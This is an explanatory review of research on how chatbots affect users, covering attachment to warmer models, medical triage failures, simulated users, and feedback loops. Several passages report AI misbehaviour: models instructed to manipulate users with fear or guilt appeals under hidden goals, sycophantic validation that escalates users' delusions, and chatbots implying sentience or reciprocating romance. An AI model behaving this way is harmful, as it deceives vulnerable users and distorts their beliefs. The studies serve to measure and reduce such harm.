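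Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by testing each group separately, which gives misleading answers. Suppose a study estimates that a chatbot increases dependence by 4 points among lonely users and 2 points among others, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the first effect is statistically significant, so a paper might report that the chatbot affects only lonely users. But the difference between the groups is 2 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is too uncertain to show that the groups differ.

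Testing many user traits makes false positives likely. If a model affects everyone equally and researchers test 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" interaction. Significant estimates also tend to be too large. If an interaction is really 1 point and its standard error is 1 point, only estimates of about 2 points or more pass the test. Corrections for multiple tests reduce false positives but make real interactions harder to detect.

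### Changing only the model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, show that changing only the model can change how attached people become to it. They altered the manner of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and one avoiding it. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number from −1 to +1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at +1 it joked, expressed feelings and showed personal interest in the user.

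The trials used a steering vector because users can override a written instruction to be friendly, though an instruction would have been easier. In simulated conversations where an instruction set the models' manner, asking for less friendliness lowered their relationship-seeking scores by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. With the steering vector, at a strength greater than any used in the trials, such requests shifted the score by less than 0.25 points. This matters for attribution because participants could do little to change the version of the model they had received.

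The two trials had 3,532 participants, all adults in the UK. In one, 2,026 people were to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered questions again about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses, a subject (emotional and personal matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

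Users normally choose the subject, so assigning it at random allows a rare comparison between something the model contributes and something the user usually contributes. The table shows average effects in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warmer instead of colder model | Emotional instead of political subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
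| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |

The model's manner affected separation distress more than the subject of conversation did, but the subject had more effect on reliance. This comparison is slightly confounded because the model had instructions to argue for one side in political conversations. Reliance here means wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, or having used its information or advice. This doesn't establish over-reliance, since nobody checked whether the advice was wrong.

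Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, +0.5, and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.27. If their results carry over to other models, a developer who makes such a model somewhat warmer will probably make users more attached to it, but making it much warmer may not.

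The warmer models had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimate for emotional health was −0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.06. This interval makes a large average effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out large effects on a minority. For example, the average effect would be zero if one user in ten lost 0.9 standard deviations and the rest gained 0.1.

People assigned emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than people assigned politics. Whether this counts as harm depends on the comparison. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics improved by 0.16 standard deviations and those who discussed emotional matters hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may therefore be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, though they did not randomly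 assign people to the single-session or month-long trial.

People found warmer models no more helpful on average (+0.2 points), but that average hid a difference between topics. Warmth seemed to make the model come across as slightly more helpful on emotional topics and slightly less helpful on political ones. Kirk and colleagues randomised both warmth and topic, so this interaction is causal.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their feelings changed over the month. About 23% came to like the AI less while becoming sadder at the end of each week, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 20 who use a warmer model instead of a colder one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.32, this implies rates of roughly 26% with the warmer model and 21% with the colder one.

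"One in 20" is a net figure. The warmer models may have kept some users out of this pattern, so by the limits given earlier, they may have led anywhere from 5% to 26% of users into it. A participant's own record can't show whether the warmer model was the cause, since the same person might have become sadder and less keen with a colder model too.

### Which users became most attached?

Kirk and colleagues also compared types of user, in an exploratory analysis that a later version of the paper leaves out of its main text. People who had used AI heavily before the trial scored 11.2 points higher on reliance and 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it. Religious participants scored 6.8 and 6.4 points higher on the same measures than secular ones. People who already liked the idea of warm, sociable AI often scored more than 15 points higher than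 those who were sceptical of it. Of 34 such differences, 33 remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Participants with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging (by 2.9 points per standard deviation) but were keener to seek AI companionship in future (by 3.2 points).

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether the combination of a warmer model and emotional topics affected some types of user more than others. None of the 104 interaction effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They conclude that vulnerable groups are more susceptible to AI in general, but not especially sensitive to the features of an AI companion.

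However, these differences don't really show that some users are more susceptible than others. A group is more susceptible if AI changes it more, but everyone in the four-week trial used AI, so there was no group without it for comparison. Religious participants may be more inclined to agree with statements about feeling sad or wanting to talk. The analysis found a main effect of the user on the scores, which may or may not reflect a larger effect of the AI on some users.

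The trial's failure to find interactions is also weak evidence that everyone responds to warmth in the same way. If the five doses were equally common, only a fifth of participants had both a warmer model and emotional subjects to discuss. Suppose half of participants have some trait. Judging by the precision of the comparison between conversation subjects, the trait would have to change the effect on separation distress by roughly 9 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even without correcting for 104 tests. The average effect of the warmer models was only 6 points, so a trait could double that effect and probably go undetected.

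### Use that people choose for themselves

Outside experiments, people choose how long they talk to a chatbot, which makes the effects of heavy use much harder to study than the effects of a model's manner. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same trial and adds data from ordinary ChatGPT users.

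The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each participant daily personal questions, daily practical questions or no set questions. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

In their revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. The chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked to it more. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it randomised the conditions but not the amount of use beyond the daily minimum.

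An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, was more favourable to voice. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. But the assignment may have affected how long people used the chatbot. Suppose only very lonely people chat by text for an hour a day, while the engaging voice also leads moderately lonely people to chat that long. Among hour-a-day users, the voice group will then be less lonely than the text group even if voice does nothing for loneliness. The engaging voice with no set questions was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, which is some evidence that the conditions did affect use.

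Participants as a whole were less lonely after four weeks but also had less contact with other people. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because the study had no comparison group that didn't use it. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who joined finished the study. If some left because of how the chatbot made them feel, comparisons among those who stayed could be misleading. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who started treatment finished, and there was no sign that dropout rates differed between conditions.

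Emotional use varies widely among ordinary users. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on the voice conversations of about 6,000 heavy users, looking for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. For most of these signs, most users showed the sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, while a few showed it in more than half. An average over all users would describe those few poorly. Emotional use also grew over time for some people and fell for others, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives explained the changes.

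The trial's clearest result about differences between users is that, among people who began with high emotional dependence or problematic use, both measures fell more with the engaging voice than with text. If this were a real difference in effect, the more engaging version would have been better for the users a cautious developer might want to keep away from it.

But the researchers measured "initial" dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, after people had been using their assigned version. Suppose the novelty of the engaging voice made some people dependent for a few days. They would score high on the first measurement and then recover, while the people who scored high with text would mostly be those with a lasting tendency to depend on chatbots. The same pattern would appear even if the engaging voice never reduced anyone's dependence. Researchers can reliably use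 a trait to identify who responds differently only if they measure it before treatment begins.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect of a companion chatbot on people's social health and relationships over 21 days. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, and people with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see it that way. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the desire for connection leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which makes it affect their social lives. But they did not randomise how humanlike people found the chatbot, so people might also have come to see it as humanlike because it had affected them.

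Their trial had 183 participants. With two equal groups and a simple comparison of scores, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. If half of the participants shared a trait, the trial would have had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between the effect on people with the trait and the effect on those without it.

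## Is testing the model alone enough?

Trials with real users can take months and thousands of participants, and may still miss large effects on small groups. Testing a model without users is much quicker and cheaper. The argument for relying on such tests is that a model's score shows which models will do more harm in use. This requires three assumptions:

1. The inputs in the test resemble what people really type.
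2. A grader can judge how harmful an output is without knowing who will read it.
3. People don't respond so differently to different models that the safer model in the test becomes the more harmful one in use.

Setting an upper limit on harm requires fewer assumptions about how people respond than producing a ranking does. If a model gives wrong advice in 5% of its answers, at most 5% of its answers can lead someone to follow wrong advice, however trusting users are. But this limit holds only if the model is wrong no more often in real use than in the test, and it doesn't cover harm to people who misunderstand or ignore good advice.

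### What gets lost between person and model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much worse models do when a person has to ask the questions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

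The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, decide what to do, and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

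On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

| | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one when talking with a user | Relevant conditions that users list, on average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
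| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| No assigned model | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Some of the loss came from what users told the model and how they asked. Llama 3 missed every relevant condition in 0.8% of cases when it was given the whole scenario, but in 33% of conversations with users. An upper limit on harm based on the 0.8% figure would have been far too low. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which would make the model less likely to list other conditions even if it had all the symptoms.

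The models also contributed to these failures. Two users sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A static evaluation could catch this kind of inconsistency by trying many wordings of the same complaint.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users' final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. It would be unfair to blame only the users, because about two thirds of the suggestions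 were wrong.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

This is strong evidence against using test scores as a limit on harm, but weaker evidence against using them to rank models. Llama 3 did best when tested alone, Command R+ did best in conversation, and users of GPT-4o listed the most relevant conditions. But the intervals for the last two comparisons overlap, and three models are too few to show whether better test scores generally go with better outcomes.

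The results for choosing the right care are less dramatic than those for naming conditions, but they matter more for safety. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so testing them without users would already have revealed much of the problem. People using the models chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, about as often as people without an assigned model. The trial therefore found no sign that the models led people to worse decisions about care, even though they made people worse at naming conditions. The differences between models also mattered less when people used them. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right care 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, but neither group of users differed significantly from people without an assigned model.

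Nobody in the trial was ill. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone working from a script, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now old. They describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do, but say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between test scores and performance in real use.

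A larger trial could help answer this. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people, assigned them to use either an AI model or an ordinary internet search, and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's clinical trials website, the model was DeepSeek, and the researchers planned to compare its users with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. The listing only describes the plan, so it doesn't settle whether the gap has shrunk.

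Expert users may get more from a model, though Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI gave doctors little or no help and did better alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors were more accurate with a model's help but sometimes relied on it when it was wrong. The 46 doctors, who had experience of skin conditions, made 736 paired decisions. The model answered some questions incorrectly, and the invitation to take part did not disclose this. The researchers chose the questions, so the doctors didn't have to decide which symptoms to tell the model about. Many of the conversations in the British trial went wrong at that step.

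Static tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the form of the questions caused much of this. The prompts made the chatbot choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask for more details. The researchers gave five newer models 17 scenarios of their own, in this exam format and as messages that a patient might type. The models chose the right level of care in 63.6% of cases in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

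The format affected some models much more than others. In one asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 correct answers to 25. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. Over all the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well above Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the exam format (72.4% against 56.5%), but the two were almost level on patient-style messages (71.8% against 71.2%). The question format alone could therefore have led a regulator to conclude that one model was much safer than the other.

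These results don't show that the models are safe for patients. No patients took part, each conversation was a single message, and the two AI models that graded the free-text answers were among the five being tested. When the researchers removed the exam instructions from the original ChatGPT Health test prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients say and what models are given in tests the "preformulation gap". Developers could narrow this gap without recruiting participants by testing models on messages from real users. The inputs would be more realistic, but the tests still wouldn't show what users do with the answers.

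### Harm in the content and harm to the reader

Some outputs are harmful no matter who reads them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their AI Snake Oil essay that safety is not a property of models, but they make an exception for child sexual abuse material. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that when testing for illegal content, testers only need to classify the output.

This category is smaller than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included sexual images of people who had not consented to them, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone has consented. A developer can have its model refuse to make any sexual images. The model will then refuse harmless requests too, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the trade-off is worthwhile.

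Bad advice, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their argument, is harder to classify. They mention an investigation in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly. A grader can mark a wrong polling date as an error without knowing anything about the voter. Advice to fast for a day is harder to grade because it may be harmless for a healthy adult and dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

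In *Safe for Whom?*, an AI grader scored the same advice about 5 out of 7 for safety without a user profile, but about 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The advice scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable users, so the score without a profile was, if anything, slightly too low for them.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether a model would adjust its advice and close the gap if users mentioned their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question, chosen either by professionals' rankings of what mattered most for safe advice or by ordinary users' rankings of what they would be most likely to mention. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the score the grader gave without seeing a profile.

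The results did not differ significantly between the professionals' ranking and the users' ranking. For health questions, the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most relevant. But what people say they would mention may differ from what they type. In the British medical trial, more than half of the opening messages that the researchers read were incomplete, so real users may gain less than the experiment suggests.

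The size of the drop from 5 to 3 is uncertain because all the scores came from one AI grader, OpenAI's o3, and no experts checked them. Kempermann and colleagues point out that the pattern was consistent across three models and two subjects. But the same grader scored all of them, so the pattern would be just as consistent if the grader tends to mark advice down whenever it reads about a poor or isolated person. The profiles may have encouraged this, because the professionals who wrote them first had to describe the risks unsafe advice would pose to each imaginary client.

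Doctors and financial advisers could check this by grading some of the same answers with and without the profiles. Some of the profiles should describe vulnerabilities irrelevant to the question, such as heavy debts in a question about sleep. If those profiles also lower the score, the grader is reacting to vulnerability in general rather than to danger in the advice.

Even if the drop is real, developers can fix it without a conversation with a live user. They can grade each answer against a range of user profiles and report the results for each group. This evaluation is still static, but it accounts for differences between readers.

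### Do manipulative models change more minds?

A grader may correctly identify harmful behaviour that has no effect on users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

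The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version a hidden goal too, but told it not to deceive anyone and did not tell it to manipulate. Afterwards, they recorded whether participants' views had changed and whether participants would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment to invest in a fund. The petitions and funds were made up, but participants learned this only at the end.

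In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% from the other version. The first version would therefore score more than three times as high on a static evaluation that counted tactics. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or actions on policy. Both did better than the cards on three of the four measures.

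The instructions to manipulate made more difference in the other subjects. They strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether using more tactics explains these results.

The version with manipulative instructions was not significantly less persuasive than the other in any reported comparison, so the count of tactics didn't reverse the ranking, though it was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The study compared two sets of instructions for one model, and the count might be a better or worse guide when comparing different models.

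Part of the explanation may be that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their views or act on them when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their views when it disparaged others or cast doubt on their surroundings. If the tactics caused these differences, counting all tactics equally could give the less persuasive model a worse score. But the researchers did not assign tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting. They also did not correct these results for the number of correlations they tested.

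Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. They call this *process harm* and distinguish it from *outcome harm*, such as a changed belief or a bad decision. Counting a model's manipulative tactics measures process harm directly, so evaluators don't need to know how the user reacted. A static evaluation may therefore be enough for someone who objects to manipulation in itself, but not for someone who wants to know how many people will lose money.

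They also conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. All twelve of their tests found differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two. However, these tests compared how often people changed their views or acted, without subtracting how often they would have done so after reading the cards. People in India may have been more willing to spend their bonus, whatever they had just read. The topics are hard to compare for a similar reason. The AI's advantage over the cards was smallest for supplements, but the supplement cards, which looked like focus-group reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

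### Can simulated users replace people?

Researchers can test whole conversations without recruiting anyone by having another AI model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this by having a model act as the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They did considerably better than real people, especially at naming conditions.

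The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Running the same simulated patient ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people, so it reveals little about differences between users.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were hard for people. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 percentage points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The coefficient for choosing the right care was 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, it was close to zero or negative.

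They consider the simulation only weakly predictive, which may be a little harsh when it comes to choosing care. Since simulated patients nearly always scored 0% or 100%, a coefficient of 0.33 means that people were about 33 points more accurate on the scenarios that simulated patients got right than on those they got wrong. A gap that size would make the simulation quite useful for identifying difficult scenarios. But with only ten scenarios, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 58 points, and the results for naming conditions don't suggest that the simulation is similarly useful there.

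Chatbots playing users differ from real people partly because developers train chatbots to be clear and cooperative, which many users are not. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. They instead trained a model on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to predict what the user would write next. It learned to reveal a request gradually, phrase it indirectly and end the conversation when a person might have.

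GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when an ordinary chatbot played the user, but 57.4% when the specially trained model did. Naous and colleagues consider the second figure more realistic because their model's messages look more like people's. Its opening messages were about as varied as those of real users, and much more varied than GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that the messages are more realistic, but only a trial in which people attempt the same problems with GPT-4o's help could show that 57.4% is closer to its success rate with real users.

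A model that writes realistic user messages may still make unrealistic decisions. In the medical trial, many people received a correct suggestion but failed to use it. A model trained to predict the next message has learned little about whether someone would go to hospital, because people usually make that decision outside the chat.

Simulated users can change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. They suggest that simulated and real people behave differently in conversation.

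Simulation is still useful for finding failures. If a model gives a simulated patient dangerous advice in reply to a plausible message, it can probably give the same advice to a person who sends that message. But a model that never fails with simulated patients may still fail with people who are vaguer, more stubborn or more easily confused.

Ibrahim and colleagues think simulation is particularly promising where experiments could hurt the people taking part, such as children or people who become emotionally attached to a chatbot. But simulations are also hardest to check against reality in those cases. They cite evidence that simulated users misrepresent marginalised groups and make their members seem more alike than they are, so an evaluation could miss the people it was meant to protect.

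### Static tests that start with people

Bean and colleagues want developers to test health chatbots on people before releasing them. In a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute, their colleague Adam Mahdi compares this to requiring clinical trials for new medicines. But a drug stays the same for decades, whereas developers had already released many newer models by the time Bean and colleagues published their results, about sixteen months after they finished collecting data.

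As a compromise, Ibrahim and colleagues propose a static test for behaviours that human experiments have linked to effects on people, which would avoid repeating the human experiments for every new model. Kirk and colleagues came close to this when they showed that a warmer manner increases attachment and then scored 100 other models for warmth. Akbulut and colleagues hoped to do something similar for manipulative tactics, but their mixed results suggest that a behaviour that looks harmful to experts can still be a poor predictor of its effect on people.

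This approach could work for medical advice. Suppose a randomized trial compared two models that differed only in whether they asked about missing symptoms, and found that the questions led more people to choose the right care. Developers could then test later models by sending them incomplete messages and counting how often they ask. This test would be cheap, and it would measure whether models seek missing information, which MedQA doesn't test because its questions already include the relevant facts.

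It would also support Cullen O'Keefe's argument in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that the model is sometimes the right place to intervene. Training a model to ask better questions changes the model, even if nobody would have known the training was necessary without watching people use one. Testing the model alone can therefore miss problems that are best fixed in the model.

The static test would be reliable only as long as the model's questions continued to help users. A developer who trained a model to pass it might produce one that asks so many questions that people give up before getting an answer. The model would still score well, and the developer would need another trial with real users to discover the problem.

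## When user and model change each other

In a conversation, the user and the model each alter what the other does next, which is called *feedback*. Someone who starts by asking about a headache may be asking about brain tumours ten messages later, partly because of what the model wrote, and the model writes about tumours partly because the user keeps asking.

A statistical interaction, by contrast, combines fixed traits. In the invented table for models A and B, trusting users are trusting before they start and stay that way. A printed leaflet could produce this kind of interaction by helping sceptical readers and misleading trusting ones, but it could not produce feedback because its text never changes.

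Feedback makes attribution harder because two users of the same model don't receive the same treatment. Liu and colleagues planted the same errors for everyone in their experiment, but in an ordinary conversation a model's later replies depend on the user's earlier messages. If Ben ends up more frightened than Ann after using the same chatbot, he may be easier to frighten, or his anxious first message may have led to more frightening replies. Comparing him only with people who received similar replies doesn't show which explanation is right, since many of them were probably anxious to begin with.

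Month-long trials that randomly assign models, like that of Kirk and colleagues, can measure a model's overall effect even when user and model change each other, because the difference between the groups includes everything that results from the conversations. These trials can't easily show how much of that effect depends on how the model responds to users and how much on how users respond to the model.

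### A loop with two gains

Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her, and we give her conviction a number. The model's reply expresses her conviction multiplied by the *model gain*. Her new conviction is the one in the reply multiplied by the *user gain*. After *n* rounds:

conviction = initial conviction × (user gain × model gain)ⁿ

With a user gain of 1.25 and a model gain of 0.9, each round multiplies the user's conviction by 1.125, so it grows about tenfold in 20 rounds. The table shows what happens if either gain is lower.

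| Conviction after 20 rounds, starting from 1 (invented figures) | User gain 1.0 | User gain 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Model gain 0.7 | 0.0008 | 0.07 |
| Model gain 0.9 | 0.12 | 10.5 |

Conviction grows only if the product of the two gains is above 1, so whether it grows depends on both the model and the user. Lowering the model's gain below 0.8, or the user's below about 1.11, would prevent growth even if the other gain stayed the same. As with other joint causes, there is therefore no natural way to divide the growth between the model and the user.

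The model with the higher gain leaves both users with conviction about 152 times as high as the other model does, so the table shows no statistical interaction on a ratio scale. Feedback can therefore be strong even when a test on that scale detects no interaction.

The model in this example would also look harmless to someone grading single replies. With a gain of 0.9, each reply expresses slightly less conviction than the message it answers, so the model seems to calm people down. After three rounds, conviction has risen by only 42%, and a tenfold increase would be hard to predict from that.

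Real conviction can't grow forever. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, allow for this with a model in which *H* is the log-odds that the user assigns to a false belief. If the user has no prior leaning either way, *H* changes at the rate:

d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh(*H*)

*a* is the product of the assistant's "echo gain" and the user's "flattery gain", and *r* measures the user's tendency to drift back towards being undecided. The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows faster than *H*, so the drift back eventually outweighs the reinforcement. If *a* is below 2*r*, the user returns to fifty-fifty. Above that threshold, the user settles into believing or disbelieving the claim, depending on small early differences. At twice the threshold, a believer settles at about 90% certainty. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate the gains from real people, so their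 equation shows how such a loop could work but not how often it happens.

A user can have a high gain without being irrational. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could become dangerously confident in a false belief when talking to a *sycophantic* chatbot, one biased towards validating what users claim. The problem persisted when the chatbot could not invent false claims, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. A spiral alone therefore doesn't show that the user was unusually gullible or ill.

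### Simulated and real conversations

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of feedback between chatbots and mental illness in *Technological folie à deux*. They argue that chatbots tend to validate users and adapt to them, while users tend to favour information that fits what they already believe. Each reply can strengthen a belief, which the user then feeds back into the conversation. They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because they often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and isolated people because they have fewer chances to check their beliefs with others.

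To test the mechanism, they ran 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a user whose team had not invited them to lunch, with varying levels of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a rise of 0.37 points in the user's next message, and a one-point rise in the user's paranoia predicted a rise of 0.45 points in the chatbot's next message.

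These results show influence in both directions, but such influence can still fade over time. No people took part, so the results describe how GPT-4o-mini responds to itself. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative, although two of them have seen similar patterns in patients at their clinics.

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison with chatbots is more figurative than accurate, because in the classic cases the person who passes on the delusion is psychotic and a chatbot is not. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it applies less to the mechanism, which requires only that the chatbot's text respond to the user's and influence the user in turn.

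Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such loops in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify conversations by their potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. Of the three kinds, severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

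Most conversations that could distort users' beliefs escalated. Users sought validation, Claude provided it, and users built on it, for example by turning a vague suspicion into an elaborate theory of organised stalking. Claude rarely invented the false belief. When users instead delegated moral judgments or decisions, most conversations stayed at the same level, so this feedback may matter more for some harms than for others.

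Sharma and colleagues also identified four *amplifying factors*: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Conversations with more severe forms of each factor generally had more potential for distortion and more signs that it had happened. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

These factors may not come from the user alone. The researchers measured them in the same conversations as the distortion, so a user's attachment to Claude, for example, may be partly a response to what Claude wrote. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured "initial" dependence after a week of use, so that measure is ambiguous for the same reason.

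The study also analyzed each conversation in isolation. In 0.048% of conversations, it found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. This is probably an underestimate because people may act on a belief without telling the chatbot, though some of these users may already have held the belief.

### What logs and case reports can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation also tended to be more than twice as long.

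In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same logs to estimate how user and model influenced each other. An AI classifier marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusion-endorsing message raised the log-odds of another, and how quickly that effect faded.

| Influence of messages endorsing delusions | Strength of one message (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
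|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

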